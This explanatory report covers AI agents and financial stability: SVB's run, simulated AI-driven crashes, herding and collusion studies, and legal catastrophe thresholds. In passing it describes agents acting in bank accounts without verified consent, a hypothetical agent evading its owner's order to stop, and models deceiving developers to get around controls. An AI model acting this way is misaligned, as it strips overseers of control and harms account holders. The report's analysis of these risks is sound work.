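Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds. After markets closed on Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise equity. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, mostly because they were above the $250,000 insurance limit per customer. Many customers knew one another and could move money by phone or computer. They withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and asked for another $100 billion on Friday, together about 85% of the bank's deposits. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, lost about $17 billion in deposits over ten days in 2008.

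SVB had set aside enough collateral to borrow only about $5 billion from the Federal Reserve. If Thursday's withdrawals were spread over ten hours, that money would have covered about 75 minutes of them. The bank owned many more bonds, but it could not move them to the Federal Reserve in time.

Regulators closed SVB on Friday morning. On Sunday evening they guaranteed all deposits there and at Signature Bank, which failed that day. The Federal Reserve also offered other banks loans based on the face value of their bonds rather than the lower market price. The guarantee required two-thirds votes at both the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Federal Reserve, then approval from the Treasury secretary, who had to consult the president first. The weekend gave them time to do this while most payment systems were closed.

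### AI agents that move deposits

The next run might be faster. In November, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who led its review of SVB's failure, warned that AI agents could notice better interest rates or signs of trouble and move customers' money by themselves (Barr, 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*). *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026) quotes him on "runs that unfold in minutes". He also said that major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts when the bank could not verify the customer's consent.

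These attempts show that agents are already reaching bank accounts, but they are not evidence of a run. Crosman (2026) reports in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that a mass withdrawal by agents is unlikely soon because of technical obstacles and because depositors tend to leave their money where it is.

The size of the risk depends on how much money agents can move without human approval. Suppose 40% of a bank's deposits are uninsured, agents control 30% of those, and 80% of the money they control leaves on the same signal. The bank loses 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 9.6%, of its deposits within minutes. A bank with cash equal to 15% of deposits could cover the withdrawals, but one with 8% would need a loan before the central bank had time to meet. News of the withdrawals might then lead human depositors to take their money out too.

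Deposit insurance would not stop every such outflow. A person with an insured deposit has no reason to flee a weak bank, but an agent told to find the best rate might move insured money anyway. If rates changed gradually, these withdrawals would be less sudden than a panic, but they could make deposits more expensive for banks and so raise the cost of loans.

Barr called for strict authentication, explicit consent for particular actions and technical limits on what agents can do. Such checks would also slow a run. Banks could go further by delaying very large transfers, though a bank that starts delaying withdrawals during a panic may frighten more customers. It would be safer for banks to place enough collateral at the central bank in advance, so that they can borrow without a new decision. Instant payment systems that work at weekends make this more important, because regulators may no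 longer have a weekend pause in withdrawals in which to act.

### A circuit breaker for AI trading

In the same June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that could stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown", but she did not propose a rule. She thought it unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does. She also said that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Barr also said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

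Existing trading halts stop AI programs along with all other traders. A switch for AI alone would need a way to identify AI orders, and it could make a fall worse if AI programs were also doing much of the buying. It would also need a trigger, but regulators cannot tell from price alone whether a faulty model or bad news is causing a fall. Traders who see a trigger coming can also rush to sell before it takes effect, as in the Chinese case. The Bank of England is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to learn which features of AI agents make them act alike. That could help regulators set limits on the agents before trading starts.

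Trading halts are also least available where households and firms are most exposed. Most government and company bonds trade through dealers, so no single exchange can stop all trading at once. Adrian (2026), of the International Monetary Fund, warns that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets. Central bank purchases are therefore likely to remain the main tool when government bond prices fall, and they take longer to start than a halt.

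### What a rescue costs

Investors who expect a rescue have less reason to hold spare cash. By 2024, hedge funds' bets on the gap between government bonds and futures had grown past their 2020 size. The trade was profitable, so the bets might have grown anyway, but the Federal Reserve's purchases in 2020 had shown that it would act if the market broke. When SVB failed, shareholders lost their money but uninsured depositors lost nothing. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation initially estimated that protecting uninsured depositors at SVB and a second failed bank would cost about $16 billion, which it charged mainly to larger banks.

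A central bank can limit this effect by lending only against good collateral, charging more than the normal market rate and buying assets at low prices. But strict terms may make institutions wait too long to ask for help.

Rescues can also conflict with the fight against inflation. In March 2020 inflation was low, so the Federal Reserve could buy bonds and cut rates together. But it kept buying until March 2022, long after the panic had ended, and inflation reached 9.1% that June. Economists disagree about how much the later purchases contributed to inflation. When SVB failed in March 2023, inflation was about 6%. The Federal Reserve lent to banks and still raised its interest rate ten days after the guarantee. It could do both because the loans were meant to relieve a shortage of cash, and the rate increase was meant to lower inflation. The Bank of England kept its 2022 gilt purchases short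 so they wouldn't interfere with its own efforts to lower inflation.

Some governments cannot afford a large rescue. In 2008 Iceland's three big banks had assets worth around ten times the country's annual output, many of them in foreign currencies. Iceland's central bank could create krónur but not euros or dollars, and all three banks collapsed within about a week. In September 2008 Ireland guaranteed bank debts worth more than twice its annual output. Rescuing the banks eventually cost the government about €64 billion, and in 2010 it had to borrow from other European countries and the International Monetary Fund. When a government is heavily indebted, doubts about its debt can also hurt its banks by pushing down the price of the government bonds they hold.

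### Recording a failure that needed a rescue

"Contained" on its own hides whether a failure would have spread without help. An assessor should record the danger before the rescue separately from the outcome after it, and give a range for the harm that the rescue prevented. For SVB, whose failure was not automated but shows the method, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 |
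|---|---|
| Outcome | Mostly contained; the US economy kept growing, though some banks tightened lending |
| Danger before the rescue | Customers had asked for most deposits; other banks were losing deposits too |
| What stopped it | Guarantee of all deposits, and loans to other banks |
| Time | More than three days, including a weekend |
| Likely harm without it | At least delayed wages at some customers; at worst, runs on many regional banks and a wider cut in lending |
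| Who paid | Shareholders, bondholders and, through the special charge, other banks |
| Needed next time | Political agreement, a solvent government and enough time |
| Judgement | Contained only because rescued, with moderate confidence |

The confidence is only moderate because the worst case never happened. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had already promised to pay uninsured customers part of their money within a week, and they would probably have recovered most of the rest later. But First Republic Bank lost about $100 billion of deposits that quarter and failed on 1 May, even with the rescue.

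Anyone estimating how often failures become dangerous should count such a case as a near miss. Leaving it out makes finance look safer than it is, while counting it as a full crisis assumes that the worst forecast was right. The "Needed next time" entry matters most when the assessor applies an old case to a new country or a faster failure, because a rescue that worked over a weekend in Washington is weak evidence that a similar one would stop a run that starts on a Tuesday morning in a country that borrows in dollars.

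## How AI changes the answers

AI makes it more likely that many investors will sell at the same moment and gives authorities less time to respond. It has much less effect on whether those investors are trading with borrowed money, which largely determined how far the damage spread in 2008 and 2022. At the end of 2026, few financial firms let AI trade or make payments by itself, so most of the evidence comes from theory and simulated markets.

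### What firms let AI do

In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), their fourth survey of AI in British finance. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which asked in detail about AI agents (systems that act instead of only giving advice).

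| What the firm's agents do | Share of full-survey firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need human approval for some actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm can appear in more than one row. Of the 105 firms, 2% is about two. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the following year. That fits Barr's remark that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

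The survey counts firms rather than money, so one large fund among the 2% could matter more than fifty small insurers among the rest. It also leaves out people who trade for themselves. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) notes that the American broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026. If each account held $20,000, which is only a guess, the agents would control $3 billion. That is about a twentieth of what leveraged funds had to sell on 5 November, but enough to move the price of a small company's shares.

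Firms already depend heavily on outside suppliers of AI. These suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood the outside systems in depth, according to 凤凰网, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety.

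Human approval slows trading but does not necessarily make it more varied. If a hundred fund managers ask the same model what to do and most accept its answer, they will sell together much as a hundred autonomous agents would. The survey's 80% figure is therefore a better guide than the 2% figure to how similarly investors might act. The 2% figure is more useful for judging how quickly they could act.

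### Shared models and data

A market can absorb one fund's sales because other investors disagree about what the asset is worth. But investors who use the same model, or different models trained on the same data, may misjudge an event in the same way. Other investors are then more likely to sell after a loss, and those sellers are less likely to find buyers.

Shared models also make it harder for rivals to take over a failed firm's work. If Knight Capital and its competitors had all relied on the same supplier's model, and the fault had been in that model, the competitors might have been unable to serve Knight's customers.

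Lenders with similar credit models could repeat the mortgage error of the 2000s, which would reduce credit without a sudden crash. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the European Systemic Risk Board, that AI relies on past data and struggles with rare events. These limitations could lead firms to take too much risk.

Researchers have begun to measure how alike AI models are. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market, in which forecasters bet on future events. Ten language models tuned to human preferences were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A standard formula shows how similar their errors must have been. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth:

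n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ten forecasters are worth only 1.4 independent ones, the correlation between them must be about 0.68. At that correlation, even a thousand would be worth less than 1.5. In a simulation by Ross and colleagues, AI traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and more capable models acted more alike. If the same is true in real markets, they may become less varied as models improve.

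Similar forecasts can lead to different trades. Two funds may agree that a share is overpriced, but one sells it while the other keeps it because it has to track an index. Language models also give different answers to the same question at different times, as Cecchetti and colleagues point out, which adds some variety.

### When one fault reaches every agent

Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) try to describe this problem mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They study a population of agents built on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model that firms adapt to their own tasks.

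Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a serious error on a given day, so there are ten errors a day on average. If the errors are independent, there will be about 19 a day on the worst 1% of days. If every error comes from a fault in a model that all the agents share, all 1,000 will make one on about one day in 100, and none will on the other days. The average is still ten a day, but the worst 1% of days have about fifty times as many errors.

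Adding agents averages out their independent errors but not the errors they share. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when agents share a model, the average loss in the worst cases stays above a fixed level, however many agents there are. A firm that tests only its own agent would see a 1% error rate whether the agent's errors were independent or shared with other agents.

Errors can also spread between agents, for example if one agent's sales lead another to sell. Nagaraj and Lee model this with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. For a single group of similar agents, a cascade can sustain itself if each harmful action leads, on average, to at least one more. This is the same condition as a feedback factor of 1 in the gilt market.

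With several groups, the condition for a self-sustaining cascade also depends on the links between them. A matrix, or table of numbers, can show the average number of harmful actions that each group sets off in itself and in every other group. The cascade can sustain itself if the matrix's spectral radius, its largest growth factor per round, is at least 1.

For example, take two groups of agents, one at banks and one at hedge funds. Each harmful action sets off an average of 0.5 more in the same group and x more in the other, so the growth factor is 0.5 + x.

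| Actions set off in the other group (x) | Growth factor | Total harmful actions from one initial error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | No limit |

Each group is stable by itself in every row, so a regulator who looked only at banks or only at hedge funds would find nothing alarming. Separating the groups would help contain a cascade but would not remove the shared fault. Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention or less dependence on the shared model can do that.

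The strongest form of the paper's conclusion, that monitoring can never replace prevention, applies to irreversible harm and assumes that no review can catch the harmful action in time. Many financial errors are at least partly reversible, since exchanges can cancel trades and central banks can lend to solvent firms. The paper is also preliminary and uses made-up numbers for illustration, so it shows how a cascade could sustain itself but not how close real markets are to that point.

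### Speed and the decision to run

Greater speed makes a failure harder to stop in time. It can also help prices recover, because fast programs can buy an underpriced share within seconds. But a lender's program that checks collateral continuously can sell a borrower's shares before the price recovers.

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses game theory to study a market after a shock. Each trader chooses to run, by selling or withdrawing funding, or to stay. A crisis happens if the share of traders who run exceeds the system's resilience, θ, which is the largest share it can withstand.

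A trader who runs neither gains nor loses money, while one who stays pays a cost c and receives b if there is no crisis. If c is £4 and b is £10, a trader who stays gains £6 if the system survives and loses £4 if it does not, so staying is worthwhile only if the chance of survival is at least 40%.

Traders have imperfect information about the system's resilience and do not know what the others will do. In the model, a trader who is undecided between running and staying treats every size of run as equally likely. If everyone who runs gets out, the critical level of resilience is then c ÷ b, or 0.4. Traders run if they think resilience is below that level, and a crisis follows.

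People who try to run may be too slow. Suppose that a person gets out with probability p, that an AI agent always gets out, and that AI agents make up a share μ of traders. The critical level becomes:

θ* = (c ÷ b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

The part in square brackets is the share of traders who would get out if everybody tried. The table assumes that people succeed half the time.

| Share of AI agents | Share who get out if everybody runs | Critical level of resilience |
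|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.20 |
| 2% | 51% | 0.204 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.40 |

A system with resilience of 0.25 would be safe from a run if all its traders were people, but not if half of them were AI agents. If every level of resilience between 0 and 1 were equally likely, the last column would also be the probability of a crisis, which doubles from the top row to the bottom. The probability hardly changes when AI agents make up only 2% of traders.

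In this model, better information makes traders behave more alike without changing the critical level. Almost all of them stay if the system is strong enough and run if it is too weak. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to make ordinary days calmer and crises faster and more severe. When traders rely mainly on the same public information, the same shock may cause a run or cause no run, depending on what traders expect one another to do.

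They also describe a trap for firms that use AI. An AI system does well on routine decisions, of which there are many, so the firm comes to trust it and gradually gives it more important ones. But financial crises are rare and differ from one another, so the system has little relevant data to learn from and is least reliable for the most important decisions.

How well the authorities prepare affects how likely a crisis is. Danielsson and Uthemann propose that the authorities develop their own AI, connect it directly to the AI of private firms, keep a register of the systems that firms use, and commit in advance to emergency lending that starts automatically. If a central bank has committed to step in after a certain fall in prices, a strategy that pays only after a larger fall is no longer attractive to AI agents.

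The paper does not estimate the size of this effect, but a small change to the example gives an idea of it. If every trader is an AI agent and an emergency facility halves the loss from staying during a crisis, from £4 to £2, staying becomes worthwhile at a 25% chance of survival (0.25 × £6 = 0.75 × £2). The critical level drops from 0.40 to 0.25, which removes three-quarters of the increase that AI caused. The facility would encourage risk, as any expected rescue does, and it might pay out after a false alarm.

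The model probably exaggerates the danger when nearly all traders are AI agents. It assumes that an AI agent always manages to sell, but some of the gilt funds that tried to sell in September 2022 found no buyers, and a faster computer would not have helped them. Speed can help one trader sell before another, but not all traders can sell at a good price. The model also does not include a market price, so it cannot show how far prices would fall or who would face a margin call.

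### Strategies that converge without agreement

Trading programs can learn not to compete hard with one another, even if nobody has told them to. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, studied this by simulating a market. Several programs had private information about an asset's value, other investors traded for reasons unrelated to that value, and a market maker set the price. The programs used reinforcement learning, meaning that they tried different trades and gradually made the more profitable ones more often.

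The trading programs earned more than they would have in a competitive market, although they never communicated. In some conditions, they learned to trade cautiously and to respond to a suspicious price move by trading aggressively for a while, which made it costly for any one program to trade more aggressively than the others. In other conditions, a program gave up a type of aggressive trade after random price moves made it look unprofitable, and so did not learn that it usually worked. All the programs made this mistake, which weakened competition.

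This kind of collusion makes markets less liquid and lets wrong prices last longer, so a quick recovery is somewhat less likely. But most of the direct harm is a steady transfer of money from other investors, which does not force anyone to sell.

Hall (2024), in the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, discussed how firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability, either because the models are unpredictable or because a program pursuing profit without constraints might collude or destabilise the market (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could also threaten the supply of liquidity. A loss of liquidity would do more harm than collusion if leveraged funds were trying to sell at the time, because there would be fewer buyers.

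### False news

AI agents that read the news can react to a false story before anyone denies it. Prices often recover quickly after the denial. In August 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. The shares regained most of the loss the same day, but investors who had sold at the bottom did not get their money back.

Wang and Saxena tested how three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, managed a single shareholding. All three sold the whole holding after reading one fake headline, and did so again after reading the Emulex press release. The researchers then built a simulated market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions as these models.

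With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the simulated market in every run. Each agent sold everything in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Even without false news, agents that sold whenever prices fell deepened a drop the size of the 2010 flash crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

That increase implies a feedback factor of about 0.47, the same as in the simulation of the 2022 gilt crisis. The match is a coincidence, because the factor depends on how much the agents own compared with everybody else, and nobody knows how much real money the 400 simulated agents represent.

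The US trading pause for individual stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline, probably because a burst of selling can end in less than the 15 seconds needed to trigger it. Two other controls, an automatic freeze on orders and a firm limit on losses, removed both effects. These controls worked outside the language model, so they did not have to wait for it to respond.

Wang and Saxena found no description of this kind of halt in 15 academic designs for trading agents. Seven of the designs came with published code, none of which enforced a loss limit outside the model. Commercial systems may be safer, but an order to sell shares a customer owns could pass all the automatic checks American brokers must run.

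### Opacity

A failure that nobody understands is hard to stop. Cecchetti and colleagues rank 11 features of AI that could make financial crises worse. They put the difficulty of monitoring AI first, dependence on a few providers second, the use of similar models third and speed fifth. The ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement, but it suggests that speed may get too much attention.

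Knight Capital's engineers made the fault worse when they tried to repair their own code. A learned model has no single line of code to correct, so the safest response may be to switch it off. Many banks may not be ready to do so. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of American banks lacked either a kill switch for AI models or a procedure for reporting their failures.

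Switching a model off can also cause trouble if many firms do it at once. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that users who discover a flaw in a system they do not understand may all abandon it in a hurry. If the system had been buying, the market would lose that demand.

Opacity also makes it easier for a slow error to grow, as the mortgage error did. A lender that cannot see why its model approves a loan is less likely to notice that the model relies on rising house prices.

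### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) suggests that AI traders are less likely than people to follow the crowd. In their experiment, Hansen and Lee gave language models a task that earlier researchers had given to finance professionals. Lee also co-wrote the paper on agents that share a foundation model.

In the task, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders act one after another. Each sees what earlier traders did and receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50 and changes after each trade to reflect what the trade reveals.

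Suppose the first trader gets a good hint and buys, which raises the price to 70. The second trader gets a bad hint. The two hints cancel out, so the asset is worth 50 on average, and the second trader should sell. In the basic version of the task, it is always rational for traders to follow their own hint, because the price already reflects what earlier traders knew, so buying only because others are buying is a mistake.

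Between 61% and 97% of the AI models' decisions were rational, compared with about half of the professionals'. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by people copying one another. But in a version of the task where following others could be profitable, the models followed others when instructed to maximise profit. They also showed some human biases.

This result is consistent with the crash that 400 simulated agents caused. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate hint, so traders who followed their own information often did different things. In the simulated crash, every agent read the same headline. If a thousand agents all follow their own reading of one false story, they will sell together without copying one another. The experiment therefore becomes less reassuring as real agents share more of their sources of information.

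The type of AI may matter too. Central banks in the euro area ran simulations comparing reinforcement-learning programs with agents based on language models. The language-model agents behaved less alike but were harder to predict, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*. Regulators who want less uniform trading might therefore have to accept trading that is harder to test in advance.

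In *Project Logos*, researchers from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the British and German central banks simulate language-model agents managing portfolios and compare them with programs that follow simple rules. They examine what makes the agents act alike, whether stress amplifies the agents' behaviour, and what might change it. The project was still under way in June 2026 (BIS, 2026) and had not reported results.

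### What simulated markets leave out

Simulated traders usually don't borrow, so when they lose money, no lender can demand more collateral. In real markets, borrowing turned a fall in prices into forced sales in 2022, and losses at lenders reduced credit in 2008. An experiment without debt can therefore show how AI might make prices fall, but not whether the damage would spread.

The earlier arithmetic roughly shows what borrowing would add. Suppose a fund has leverage of 4 and has to sell if its leverage passes 7.5, and that prices do not recover before anyone checks.

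| | Crash without AI agents | Crash with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in prices | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Share of the fund's equity lost | 37% | 69% |
| Leverage after the fall | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| Does the fund have to sell? | No | Yes |
| Sales needed per £100 of original assets to return to leverage of 4 | None required | £52 |

The fall in prices is less than twice as large with the AI agents, but it is enough to push the fund past its limit and force it to sell. Those sales would push prices down further, which could take other funds past their limits. If the fund had leverage of 2, neither crash would force it to sell. Whether the same AI agents are dangerous could therefore depend on how much leverage the funds in a market have.

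Simulations also tend to leave out the people who would normally respond. A real fund manager might override an agent, and a bargain hunter might buy after reading that a headline was false. Simulations usually omit clearing houses and central banks too. Some of these omissions make a simulated market look more fragile than a real one, but leaving out debt makes it look safer.

Harm might also start outside finance. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), written for the European Central Bank, considers the use of AI in finance and in the rest of the economy together. Cecchetti and colleagues give an example that none of the market simulations would capture. If an AI system controlling a power grid or telecoms network failed, it could stop digital payments and trading and cause a financial crisis.

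### What the two sides disagree about

The best argument for alarm about AI in finance is that sensible agents, reacting to the same information with similar models, can produce a result that none of their owners wanted. The Bank of England's Breeden said that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded in the same way to similar prompts (The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026)). In November the Bank's financial stability committee examined a similar risk in payments, trading and investment services (Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026)). The recent control failures that worried the Bank involved groups of interacting agents as well as single ones.

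Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that firms will keep people in charge as they promise, because a firm that removes them can trade faster than its rivals. If AI does make markets calmer on ordinary days, firms and regulators will see years of good results while the danger grows.

One reason for reassurance is that AI is allowed to do little. Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk at that time from the use of AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The most autonomous agents were still rare a year later. Hansen and Lee's experiment suggests that AI can be less likely than people to follow the crowd. Simple limits outside the model prevented the simulated crashes. Most importantly, AI does not by itself increase a fund's debt or reduce a bank's equity. The severe crises needed both borrowed money and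 a shortage of buyers, and regulators already know how to limit borrowing.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Hall's 2025 statement was about how firms were using AI then, and his 2026 warning was about what autonomous agents could do, so both can be right. Even in Danielsson and Uthemann's model, a market with 2% AI agents is almost as safe as one with none.

The reassuring and alarmed views differ more deeply on whether agents that behave well in normal conditions will also do so in a crisis. The reassuring view is that firms can test agents, add limits and expand their use gradually, as they have with other trading software. The alarmed view is that tests will miss the most important problems, because a real crisis will differ from anything in the data and because each firm tests its own agents separately. The flash crash supports the alarmed view, since the fast traders behaved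 much as they always did. The external limits that worked in Wang and Saxena's simulation support the reassuring view, because a limit on losses works even if nobody predicted what would cause them.

The two sides also differ on how much AI will increase borrowing, and there is hardly any evidence. An AI system that makes returns look steadier could lead lenders to accept less collateral, as risk models did before 2008. Danielsson and Uthemann mention the danger that AI will set margins too low, which would encourage risky positions while making them more dangerous. If that happened, AI would weaken the strongest part of the reassuring case. Supervisors could check for this now by comparing the collateral lenders demand from funds that use AI and from similar funds that don't.

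A test that covered AI agents, their owners' debts and their lenders together would do more to settle the argument than another simulation of traders without debt. The Bank of England told Parliament in April 2026 that its tests would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The Bank also runs a system-wide exercise that follows a shock through funds, insurers and banks. It was considering AI, among other subjects, for the next exercise but had not decided by October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

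## How much harm would count as a catastrophe?

Researchers usually use "catastrophe from AI" to mean deaths on a huge scale, or a permanent loss such as people losing control of their future to machines. A financial crisis can put millions of people out of work and still fall far short of that. Financial crises have often caused severe recessions. They have contributed to mass death much more rarely, mainly through poverty and politics, and none has permanently damaged humanity's prospects.

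### Recession, mass death and permanent loss

Economists measure a recession by lost output and jobs. Robert Barro and José Ursúa use the term "macroeconomic disaster" for a fall of at least 10% in output or consumption per person. Even a fall of that size normally ends, and people can rebuild afterwards.

Researchers who study mass death measure catastrophes by the number of people killed. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote that an event with 10 million deaths would count as a global catastrophe and one with 10,000 would not, but they did not set an exact threshold. Some other researchers set it at a tenth of the world's population, now about 800 million people.

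The test for permanent loss is whether humanity could recover. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so might a world in which AI systems made every important decision and people could never regain control, even if nobody had died.

Money is a poor common measure for these harms. Bostrom and Ćirković also counted a loss of $10 trillion as a global catastrophe. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated in 2013 that the 2007–09 crisis cost the United States $6 trillion to $14 trillion in lost output. The crisis may therefore have met their financial threshold while causing far fewer deaths than their threshold for deaths requires.

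### A billion-dollar loss under three sets of rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a much lower threshold. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

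- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the law, "loss of value of equity" also does not count as a loss of property. Equity here most naturally means shares and other ownership stakes, so a fall in share prices, however large, cannot meet the threshold by itself.

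New York's RAISE Act will apply almost the same test from 1 January 2027. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same thresholds, list of conduct and exclusion for equity as California's law. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

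Under the European Union's AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The EU sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars lost. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can comply with the Act. Developers who sign the code must always assess the risks of mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include threats to critical infrastructure and "economic security".

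The European Commission says most developers of the most advanced models have signed the code. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying law in August 2026.

The table applies these rules to several losses, assuming that a frontier model is involved.

| Event | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent makes bad trades and loses its owner $1.2 billion | No, because a bad trade is not on the list of conduct | Probably not a systemic risk, but possibly reportable as serious harm to property |
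| The agent evades its owner's order to stop and then loses $1.2 billion | Possibly | Possibly, as loss of control |
| An unsupervised agent steals $1.2 billion from bank accounts | Yes | Probably, as a cyberattack or loss of control |
| Many agents sell at once and shares lose $1 trillion of value | No, because of the equity exclusion | Possibly, if the damage spreads across the EU market |

The case of the agent that evades an order to stop is hard to settle because the American laws do not define evading control. A court might also exclude a loss on shares as a loss of value of equity. A loss on bonds or derivatives would be harder to exclude, since both laws count intangible property as property. An earlier California draft, described by the California State Assembly, covered "damage to rights in money or property", which would have fitted a trading loss more easily. Its threshold for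 deaths and injuries was 100 people.

It is also unclear what counts as a single incident. If a thousand firms use agents built on one model and each loses $2 million on the same morning, the total is $2 billion. Whether the law applies could depend on whether a court treats those losses as one incident or a thousand.

One billion dollars is only about 0.003% of a year's American output, and 50 deaths are a tiny fraction of 10 million. The low thresholds make sense because these laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A loss above the legal threshold may not threaten civilisation, and one below it may still be harmful. An AI system that escaped with $20 million would fall far below the property threshold but might be much more dangerous than one that lost $2 billion on bonds. California's law partly allows for this by requiring developers to report a model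 that deceives them to get around their controls, when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if it has caused no loss.

### The Great Depression and the crisis of 2008

The Great Depression of the 1930s is the usual example of the worst that a financial crisis can do to an economy.

| | Fall in output | Peak unemployment | Year output regained its old level |
|---|---|---|---|
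| United States, from 1929 | About 26% | About 25% | 1936 |
| United States, from 2007 | About 4% | 10% | 2011 |
| Greece, from 2007 | About 26% | About 28% | Not by 2024 |

By Barro and Ursúa's standard, the Depression and the Greek crisis were disasters and the American recession after 2007 was not. Greece did about as badly as the United States had in the 1930s, and its recovery was much slower. Greece shared a currency with other countries, so it could not create money for a rescue or let the currency fall to help exporters.

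About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. One of the Depression's many causes was the gold standard, a rule under which governments promised to exchange their currency for gold at a set price. This limited how far they could cut interest rates or lend to banks. Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs found in 1985 that countries that left the gold standard earlier tended to recover sooner. The gilt crisis was similar in that funds followed a rule that made the fall in gilt prices worse, but governments could leave the gold standard whenever they chose.

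### Deaths fell in America and rose in Africa

The recession that followed the 2008 crisis probably saved lives in the United States. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2025), in *Lives versus Livelihoods*, compared 741 local areas, some of which the recession hit much harder than others. For each percentage point that unemployment rose in an area, its age-adjusted death rate fell by 0.5%. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points nationally, which implies a 2.3% fall in the death rate for at least ten years. The country had about 2.4 million deaths a year before the recession, so a fall of that size would mean roughly 55,000 fewer deaths a year.

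About three-quarters of the reduction was among people aged 65 or over, few of whom had jobs. Less economic activity meant cleaner air, and Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that this explains at least a fifth of the fall in deaths and possibly all of it. When the team surveyed more than 300 experts, half predicted that the recession had increased deaths and only 27% predicted a decrease.

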